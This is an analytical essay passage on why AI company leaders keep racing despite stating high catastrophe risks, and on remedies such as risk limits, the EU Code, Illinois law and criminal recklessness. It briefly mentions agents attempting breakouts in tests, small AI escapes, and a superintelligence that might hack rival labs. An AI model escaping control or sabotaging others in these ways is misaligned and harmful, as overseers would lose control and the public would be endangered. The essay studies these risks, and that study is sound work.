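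Armstrong and colleagues describe something close to migration. If the race takes time, they write, each team cuts its precautions slightly, then slightly more as the others do the same. If two teams know nobody's capabilities, and μ and e are both 1, a team gains twice as much as it loses from the first small cut below full safety. Each later cut brings a smaller gain, because a win that may end in disaster is worth less. The teams stop cutting when the risk of disaster reaches 50 per cent, because the gain then no longer exceeds the loss.

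Workers who cannot see the limit have no such stopping point, so they may continue until something goes wrong. Awareness of the risk can therefore stop the migration, though in this example only once there is a 50% chance of disaster.

Competition does not obviously explain why the leaders are so open about the danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* recalls that pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max, which cost lives. AI companies are under similar pressure, yet some of their leaders speak openly about the worst that could happen. Perhaps this is because Boeing could have fixed its aircraft alone, while a leader who thinks that only a common limit can make the AI race safe has to persuade governments and rivals that the danger is real.

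A gradient still acts on people who can name it. The officers at Zeebrugge, for example, knew that managers wanted them to sail early. Unlike those officers, AI leaders have created part of the pressure they face. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In thezvi's view, Anthropic's attempt to lead the race to raise standards induces others to race as well. OpenAI wrote in its November statement that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. These may be good reasons to want competition, but a company that gives them can't also describe the race as purely an outside pressure.

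The word "gradient" seems reasonable for the pressure on a single company, which has to take most of its rivals' conduct as given. It fits less well for the leaders as a group, because if the heads of the three or four strongest companies changed course together, much of the pressure on each of them would disappear. They also influence how much losing matters through what they promise investors and how they talk about each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

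Amodei describes one attempt to create pressure towards safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in those practices. If he is right, competition for staff can act as a counter-gradient. But this works only for practices that attract recruits, and slowing down may not be one of them.

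If competition is what keeps the companies hurrying, their conduct should also change when an enforced limit binds all of them. In the two-company game at e = 0.5, hurrying gains a company about 0.14 whatever its rival does, so any larger penalty would make both companies careful. Amodei's proposed waiting period would be a reasonable real test if Congress made it law. A US law would not bind Chinese companies, though, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and so probably an international agreement. If the companies kept hurrying under a purely American limit, they could still blame competition from China.

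Obeying the law would not prove much by itself, because companies obey laws for many reasons. Supporting the bill when it was about to pass, spending the waiting period on safety, and not relabelling ordinary research to fit the exemptions would be more telling. If a company kept looking for ways around a limit that bound all its serious rivals equally, it would have to be hurrying for some reason other than competition.

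## The explanation from ideology and from who stays

If a company kept hurrying after a common limit had bound all its rivals, its leaders might believe that advanced AI has to be built. Ideology here means a shared belief system in which it is already settled that the technology will or should exist, so the stated risk does not count as a reason to stop. A leader who acts on conviction also thinks he is right to continue, but he would stop if the risk were high enough. For example, he might carry on at a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe but stop at 40. A leader who would carry on at any figure is acting on ideology, and the risk he states plays no part in his decision.

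### Beliefs that leave no room for the number

The most common belief of this kind is that advanced AI is inevitable. In June 2025 Musk said he had been "dragging my feet" on AI and humanoid robots because he did not want to make *Terminator* real. He said he then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he could be either a spectator or a participant. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes this alongside his remark the following month about wanting to be alive to see how AI turns out. Musk was already a participant by that summer, since he had co-founded OpenAI ten years earlier and xAI was about two years old.

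The claim that AI is inevitable resembles the replaceability argument but is stronger. A founder who relies on replaceability has to compare the risk her company removes with the risk it adds. Someone who thinks AI is coming regardless can skip that comparison, and even a 90 per cent chance of disaster would give him no reason to stay out of the field. But a technology that is bound to arrive could still arrive ten years later, or be built by safer developers. The belief can also be self-fulfilling if several companies each build AI because they expect the others to.

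*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, connects this attitude to technological determinism, the belief that technology is the main driver of social change and that nobody can stop it. In the doctrine it describes, technology also should drive change, because such change is good in itself and better than other ways of solving problems.

Fear of AI can also be a reason to build it quickly. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that many AI researchers expect the first superintelligence to stop all other AI research, perhaps by hacking the other laboratories or destroying their data centres. A researcher who believes this, and thinks he can build a safe system, should work as fast as he can. If he comes to think that AI is more dangerous, he has even more reason to build it before somebody careless does.

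A few people deny that the worst outcome would be so bad. *Making Sense of the Death Race* repeats an account of an argument in which Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of favouring humans over digital life. It also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who asked whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". This is the clearest example of ideology, but it does not explain the conduct of the leaders who have given high estimates of the risk. They describe catastrophe as something to avoid, and Musk argued against Page.

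### Transhumanists, longtermists and accelerationists

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) offers the most ambitious ideological explanation. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven movements, including transhumanism, which aims to take people beyond their biological limits, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the pursuit of AGI come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They say its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use the language of safety to evade accountability. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, for which people can develop safety protocols.

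Part of the lineage is easy to see. Bostrom's hope of lives lasting 1,400 years, for example, is plainly transhumanist. But the origin of a belief does not show whether it is true, and people in these movements disagree about what to do. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), which sets out the charge against them, describes them as "distinct but overlapping communities". *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* notes that longtermism can lead people either to criticise AI development as an existential risk or to see AGI as necessary for humanity's future. Longtermism arguably favours the critics, because extinction is much worse if future generations count. The recommendation to build narrower systems does not depend on this history. An engineer with no view on eugenics might accept it because narrow systems are easier to test.

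Effective accelerationists want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a similar case in his 2023 manifesto, writing that any slowing of AI would cause deaths and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes this passage and treats it as a longtermist obligation. That seems wrong, because Andreessen's examples are present-day deaths from causes such as car crashes and pandemics. He also leaves out the lives that safety research might save during a delay, whereas Bostrom weighs those lives against such deaths.

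Accelerationism may well have influenced investors and politicians, but it explains little about Amodei, Altman and Musk. All three supported a slowdown in September 2026, which they would have been unlikely to do if they thought of delay as murder.

### Why the ideological explanation is hard to test

Some critics think belief in superintelligence does harm even if nobody can build it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames the July break-in at Hugging Face on this attitude. He grants that OpenAI's planned share sale may also have created pressure, but says his conversations with people connected to the companies persuaded him that futurist ideas matter more. *Empire of AI*, Karen Hao's 2025 book on OpenAI, also describes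 a near-religious belief in AGI, shared by staff who hoped for it and staff who feared it.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August, before Newport concluded in an essay that the companies "seem incapable" of reform, and the three leaders called for a slowdown within days of the essay. Newport may still be partly right, because the pauses were short and the calls required little of the leaders. But the pauses and calls do count against the idea of an ideology so fixed that no evidence of danger can affect what a company does.

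A looser version of this explanation fits almost any behaviour, because a leader who speeds up can be described as pursuing utopia and one who slows down as fearing the apocalypse. Both motives can belong to the TESCREAL bundle. Interviews may not settle the matter, since Globaia's summary of the paper by Gebru and Torres cautions that many people working on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) hears "theological overtones" in talk of a threshold that leads to destruction or salvation, but thinks that speculating about the worldviews of technology billionaires could waste a lot of time.

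Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, makes the complaint about the companies themselves, calling Anthropic's case for building superintelligence "unfalsifiable circular logic". She quotes its warning that slowing down could leave everyone less safe if it lets "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Outsiders can test this part of the case by checking whether less careful companies close the gap when a leading one pauses. Her criticism is more convincing about the next step, the assumption that everyone would be safer if AI began rapidly improving itself at Anthropic rather than somewhere else, because nobody can check that until it happens.

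An ideological explanation would be more believable if its proponents stated in advance what a believer would refuse to do. A leader who believes AI is inevitable, for instance, would be expected to keep building as the evidence of danger gets worse, and to find a new reason if he loses the old one. A pause that required enough sacrifice to be strong evidence of conviction would also be strong evidence against a belief in inevitability. The conduct of less worried companies shows that leaders don't need this belief to pursue AI. Microsoft, for example, invested billions of dollars in OpenAI under Nadella, who was not worried about AGI.

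### Who leaves and who stays

A company can also become more willing to take a risk without anybody holding a rigid ideology. People who find the risk intolerable leave or never join, so the company's staff become more accepting of it on average, even though nobody changes their mind.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. All of them, including later recruits, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. Half think the company should stop because the risk is too high, while the other half would carry on. Each year, 20 per cent of the first group leave, compared with 5 per cent of the second. The company replaces everyone who leaves, but only one recruit in five thinks it should stop, because most people with that view do not apply. After four years, the share of staff who want to stop has fallen from 50 to about 27 per cent. If the rates never changed, that share would eventually settle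 at about 6 per cent. A survey of risk estimates would not detect this change, because everyone would still put the risk at 20 per cent.

There is some evidence of selection in the industry. Fortune (2026) reports that Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, and that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in 2024 amid disputes over how much to prioritise safety. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that several people working on safety left major companies in the months before September 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge predicts that the worried group will naturally "disappear" from the companies, though it expects the companies to try to keep them.

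But people who leave a company do not always leave the field. Sutskever went on to found Safe Superintelligence, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Departures may therefore sort people between companies as well as remove them from the field. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports a comparison consistent with this from Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly.

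Money probably affects who leaves, and when. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares. Someone who is worried but waits for their shares to vest spends that time among people who are staying.

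Selection may have been strongest when the companies were founded. *Making Sense of the Death Race* claims that the people who really understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", and that those who did start one had found a way to convince themselves it would be fine. Its authors say they spoke to many of the founders beforehand, but they also want to stop the development of superintelligence. Their claim could be true by definition, if founding a company is itself taken as proof that the founder had not understood.

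Some evidence seems to count against the idea that worried people steadily leave. If they did, we would expect senior staff to be the calmest, but Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". More than 1,000 employees signed the July letter about slowing AI development and, as far as anyone knows, mostly kept their jobs. Christiano joined OpenAI's board while saying that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Chivers reports that he joined to reduce that risk.

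These cases show that companies are not losing everyone who thinks the danger is great. They are less of a problem for the idea that the people who stay are those more willing to tolerate the danger, as in the example. A senior employee may be more concerned than a new recruit and also more willing to work despite that concern, because equally concerned colleagues who were less willing have left. Marks's remark is also only one person's impression of one industry, and senior people may be more worried because they see more of what unreleased models can do.

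### How continuing changes the reasons

Self-justification changes the views of the people who stay. Someone who has put years into a project, and owes their income and reputation to it, has a motive to believe that the work was right. They can come to believe this without lying, just by examining the arguments for stopping a little more critically than the arguments for going on.

People can justify building AI by changing their opinion of their rivals, even if they still think AI is just as dangerous. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. Concluding that AI is fairly safe would be a more obvious justification, but if Marks is right about senior staff, this is not what has happened at Anthropic.

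In the invented game between two companies, a leader did better by hurrying once his enmity, meaning how much he minded a rival's safe win, was above about 0.21. Suppose his enmity starts at 0.1 and rises by 0.03 each year as he comes to think slightly worse of his rival. After four years it is 0.22, and he switches from being careful to hurrying, even though his estimate of the danger has not changed.

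*Making Sense of the Death Race* observes that researchers now often cite China as the reason they have to build AI, although OpenAI's founders did not say this when they began. The paper suggests, as a guess, that the reason came after the decision. The reason may still be sincere, since Chinese companies were much weaker competitors in 2015 than they are now. Nolan says that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe. That hope may be correct, but it deserves more suspicion than the argument about China because it can justify building every new model.

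People can also get used to a level of risk. *Making Sense of the Death Race* says bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The low end of Amodei's range is 10,000 times that, yet AI researchers compare such figures in ordinary conversation. They also spend their nights and weekends, according to Axios, with like-minded people discussing how AI could cure cancer or destroy humankind, and in those circles a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe is a moderate opinion.

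*Making Sense of the Death Race* quotes the researchers Hyman and Silver on a precedent from anaesthesia. In the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from anaesthesia. The rate stayed at about that level for more than two decades and later fell by a factor of more than 100. The profession had studied the deaths extensively, so ignorance was not the problem. Hyman and Silver think anaesthetists had grown used to a rate that was very good by health care standards, and so treated each death as an unforeseeable misfortune.

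Selection and self-justification both happen gradually, without anyone deciding on them, so drift may affect what people in a company believe as well as what they do. Rasmussen's diagram shows behaviour moving toward a limit, but here the amount of danger people will accept is also moving. A company could still follow all its original procedures and yet have become more willing to take the risk. Worried employees act as a counter-gradient to this drift, and each one who leaves weakens it inside the company, even if the resignation adds to outside pressure.

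A company could tell which process was at work by asking its employees every year what chance of catastrophe would make them want to stop, and keeping the answers of those who left. If the average rose while each person's answer stayed the same, departures and hiring would explain the change. If individual answers rose, the likely cause would be self-justification, unless people could point to something they had learned.

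## What open risk acceptance changes for prevention and responsibility

Rasmussen's preferred remedy for drift is to make the safety boundary visible and give people practice in working near it. This does little to restrain a chief executive who already says publicly that his industry may cause a catastrophe. If he continues because of competition, conviction or ideology, other measures are needed to stop him. He is also harder to excuse than a ferry crew that did not see the danger, although it may be difficult to hold him legally responsible.

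### What a visible boundary can still do

Rasmussen favoured making boundaries visible partly because people tend to use up a wider safety margin, which is the usual alternative. If the design that widens the margin also leaves less room to recover from a mistake, it can make the system more dangerous. An AI company could make this error by installing better monitoring and then giving its agents more freedom because of it.

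He meant an operational boundary. He wrote that no control system performs better than its "measuring channel", and that people need information in a form that matches what they can do. A 25 per cent chance of disaster does not meet this standard, because an engineer cannot use it to judge whether a test environment will contain a new model or whether another team has switched on the monitoring. Staff who all know the chief executive's p(doom) could still set up a test wrongly.

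Rasmussen's remedy therefore still suits the incidents of 2026. When OpenAI had agents try to break out of its own research systems, this was close to the practice he recommended. But practice is useful only where people can recover from a mistake, as a driver can when learning to handle a skid in an empty car park. Nobody can rehearse losing control of a system that could kill everyone, because there might be no one left to learn from the mistake.

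Better information may also help when nobody knows where the boundary is, because a leader who openly accepts a risk might change his mind if he knew more. Suppose that developers lose control of their models at a point equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 120 on an invented scale of capability. A company plans to train a model at 90, and its leader accepts the 25 per cent chance that this is too far. If research showed that the boundary was below 100, the chance would rise to 50 per cent and he might stop. If it showed that the boundary was above 100, he could go ahead safely.

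Safety campaigns work differently on a leader who has already said that AI is dangerous. He doesn't need to be persuaded of the danger, but an open letter can still make it harder for him to carry on, for example by putting off recruits.

### Remedies for competition, conviction and ideology

If competition keeps the companies hurrying, they need a binding common limit, as several of their leaders have said. Writing one would be slow. Rasmussen reported that American regulators typically took six to ten years to develop adequate detailed rules, so lawmakers turned to broader duties that specify a result and let companies choose the method. AI models change every few months, so a common limit would probably have to take this form too. Rasmussen noted that under such duties safety becomes one criterion among many in everyday decisions, which seems risky when companies are competing to move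 fast and the other criteria are so pressing.

Leaders who act on conviction need someone else to check their premises. The most doubtful premise in the replaceability argument concerns how much a company speeds up its rivals. The evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could examine models and safeguards but would learn little about this effect. Reviewers with no shares in any of the companies could estimate it by interviewing several companies in confidence.

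An ideological leader, who would carry on at any level of risk, could ignore such a review, so restraining one requires an outside authority that can refuse permission. That authority would also work on the other kinds of leader, which makes it useful when nobody can tell which kind a leader is. But it might set the limit in the wrong place if it did not know where the boundary was. It might also have its own reasons to hurry, and a government that believes it is in a race with China would not obviously be more cautious than Amodei.

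### The limits in other industries

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets limits on the risk of death that an industry may impose. A risk above 1 in 1,000 a year is unacceptable for all but exceptional groups of workers. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". A risk below 1 in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Most industries stay well below the upper limits. In 1999–2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work.

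Extinction caused by AI would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. Extinction estimates and HSE's limits can therefore be put in the same units. The table assumes that the risk is the same every year and that an air accident kills everyone on board.

| Figure | As stated | One person's risk of death per year |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly acceptable risk, UK | 1 in a million a year | 0.0001% |
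| Aviation target, all aircraft systems | 1 accident in 10 million flight hours | 0.001% for someone who flies 100 hours a year |
| Upper limit for the public, UK | 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.01% |
| Upper limit for workers, UK | 1 in 1,000 a year | 0.1% |
| Hinton's estimate for AI | 10–20% within 30 years | 0.35–0.74% |
| Hubinger's estimate for AI | More than 10% within 10 years | More than 1% |

Hubinger's estimate is at least 100 times the limit for the public. Amodei's 25 per cent is too broad for the table because it isn't limited to extinction, and it covers no stated period. If he had meant extinction, the risk would have to be spread over nearly 2,900 years to meet the limit for the public.

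Aviation's best-known safety target, one in a billion per flight hour, applies to each separate failure that could cause a fatal accident, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 of these possible failures, so the target for all its systems together is one accident in 10 million hours. Hubinger's 10 per cent covers ten years and every way in which AI could kill everyone, so the closer comparison is with the target for all systems. Converted to an hourly rate, his figure is about 12 times that target. Comparing 10 per cent directly with one in a billion would wrongly suggest that AI was 100 million times too dangerous. The ratio of 12 doesn't take into account the number of deaths, which is a few hundred at most in an air accident.

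Under a separate criterion for accidents with many deaths, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if it is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes that an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare. For an accident that killed 8 billion people, the limit would be about once in 800 billion years. HSE never intended the criterion to be used this way, and warns that it may not be suitable even for a dam failure.

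All these comparisons set a personal judgement against a limit designed for engineering estimates. Hubinger could be wrong by far more than a factor of 100, and HSE calls its limits guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks. Still, a chemical company would be unlikely to reassure an inspector by saying that its 10 per cent estimate was only a guess. Under the withdrawn guidance, operators had to analyse a risk more thoroughly the closer it seemed to the intolerable level.

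British practice also includes a test that depends less on the number. Operators must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under the guidance, operators ask themselves what more they could do and why they have not done it. They must take a sensible precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, and they must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. OpenAI would have found the second question awkward after the July break-in, because it concluded that safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the incident.

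Applied to human extinction, this test could justify enormous spending. A safeguard that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation. The guidance valued preventing a death at £1.65 million in 2008, so the safeguard would be worth about £13 billion. But nobody could show that a safeguard had reduced the risk by one in a million.

### Who decides what is acceptable

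HSE sets a limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers, who get a job in return for the risk. It also does not let the operator decide what risk is tolerable. Its criterion for accidents with many deaths came from a study of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE published its guidelines on nuclear risk in response to his report.

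Ministers can accept a risk for the public without giving every resident a veto, which is a practical answer to the consent objection. But the people living near Canvey Island could vote against those ministers. Most of the people an American AI company puts at risk cannot vote in the United States, so even if Congress accepted the risk, they could not vote against its members.

The safety chapter of the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI lets the companies that sign it make the first decision about whether a risk is acceptable, using criteria they define themselves. They divide each major risk into measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin in case their tests miss something or their safeguards fail. They may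 go ahead only if they find the risk acceptable. Otherwise they must take steps such as restricting the model or adding safeguards, and then reassess the risk.

The tiers resemble the capability thresholds that METR had already found in nine of the twelve companies' safety frameworks. The Code does not specify how much risk is too much, and it has companies judge each model's risks separately. A leader could therefore think that AI as a whole has a 20 per cent chance of ending in disaster and still find each of his company's models acceptable.

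The Code's most useful requirement may be that a company must tell the AI Office which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasons for going ahead. OpenAI's 2023 promise to change its plans if the balance of risks shifted included no such conditions. Companies must also revise their reasoning if an incident or near miss seriously undermines it, which makes it harder to treat a string of near misses as normal. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) points out that companies may comply with EU law in other ways. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include recalling models, took effect only in August 2026.

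Illinois will require a yearly independent audit of whether companies follow their own rules, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as going further than California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* imposes this duty from 2028 on developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must see unredacted documents and cannot have a financial interest in the company, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report.

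An auditor could have given an independent opinion on OpenAI's February 2026 reading of its framework, though perhaps not until months after the release. But the audit would not cover whether the framework itself allows too much risk. Before the governor signed the Illinois law, the law firm Akerman observed that it leaves such judgements to the public and others. The law defines catastrophic risk partly as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, close to the number in HSE's criterion, but sets no frequency at which such an event would be intolerable.

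The Act probably does more against structural secrecy. Employees who work on the most serious risks can report a substantial danger to the authorities even if the company has broken no law. Large companies must also give them an anonymous internal channel, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. But the July break-in might not have counted as a "critical safety incident" that a company must report to the state, because most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The state could therefore not learn of the small escapes that would best reveal drift.

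The penalties are also too small to change a race. A company pays at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the earlier two-company game, a penalty had to exceed about 14% of the value of winning to make both companies careful. A $3 million penalty would be large enough only if winning were worth less than about $21 million.

### Whether open acceptance is recklessness

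Under section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American state criminal laws, a person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act in his situation. He causes a result knowingly only if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it, so a leader who estimates a 25 per cent chance of disaster is closer to recklessness than to knowledge.

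Prosecutors often struggle to prove that a defendant was aware of a risk. *Beyond Belief*, a law article, argues that courts should ask how strongly the defendant held a belief as well as whether it was reasonable. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that a gun is unloaded may have good grounds for thinking so, but he also knows there is a 1 in 10 chance that it is loaded. An AI company leader's stated p(doom) is unusually direct evidence that he was aware of a risk, and American courts generally allow prosecutors to use a defendant's own statements against him.

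But a leader's interviews would be much weaker evidence than an internal test result or a written warning from staff. Amodei's percentage covers the whole industry, and a court would want to know what he believed about the particular model that caused the harm. Similarly, Stockton Rush's public remarks showed his attitude to safety but not whether he knew that the Titan's hull was damaged.

A prosecutor would also have to show that the risk was unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's Reporter, who led its drafting, as explaining that a person may create even a substantial risk without being reckless if he has a proper purpose, as a surgeon does. An AI leader could say that he was trying to cure diseases or to keep the technology away from someone more careless. The prosecutor could reply that a surgeon's patient normally agrees to the operation.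 The jury would then have to decide whether the company had made the world safer, which nobody has managed to measure. The prosecutor would also struggle to call one leader's conduct a gross deviation if every competitor took similar risks with the government's encouragement, so the leader could use what the industry had come to treat as normal as a legal defence.

Causation would be another obstacle, because a catastrophe might involve several companies' models, a malicious user and a government that reacted badly. The replaceability argument would probably not help the defence much here, since the law does not usually excuse causing a death on the ground that someone else would have caused it anyway.

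There has also been no catastrophe to prosecute so far. Some offences, such as reckless endangerment, require no injury, but the prosecutor would still have to prove a real danger, and a guess about the next ten years is weak evidence. If AI caused human extinction, no court would be left to hear the case. The threat of punishment might deter leaders from risking smaller disasters, but it is unlikely to have much effect on someone who already accepts a substantial chance of his own death.

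### The cost of punishing candour

If public risk estimates became evidence of a crime, lawyers would tell leaders to stop giving them. The rule would put Amodei at greater legal risk than Altman or Huang, even if all three companies' work were equally dangerous. Companies might also avoid running tests whose results would look bad in court. Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old pledge to pause. With fewer honest records, staff would know less about how close they were to the boundary, and ordinary drift would become more likely.

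Existing law already creates some of this incentive. Rasmussen cites American employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognised hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm, a duty that gives them a reason not to recognise a hazard.

This is a good argument against punishing the statement itself, but it does not justify immunity for what the speaker does next. If it did, a leader could protect himself by announcing a danger before creating it. Silence is also legally risky, since a company that sells shares can get into trouble for hiding a serious risk from investors.

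Illinois has found a reasonable compromise. Its Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that called the risk "very low" after assessing it as higher could face a penalty, but one that honestly gave a high estimate should not. Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models, so they cannot avoid the subject altogether.

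Requiring every large developer to give a regulator its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe, with reasons, would protect candour even better, because no company would stand out for giving one. The EU's Code comes close to this by requiring signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, but it lets them use a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. A company could therefore avoid writing down a number that its chief executive has already given in a podcast interview.
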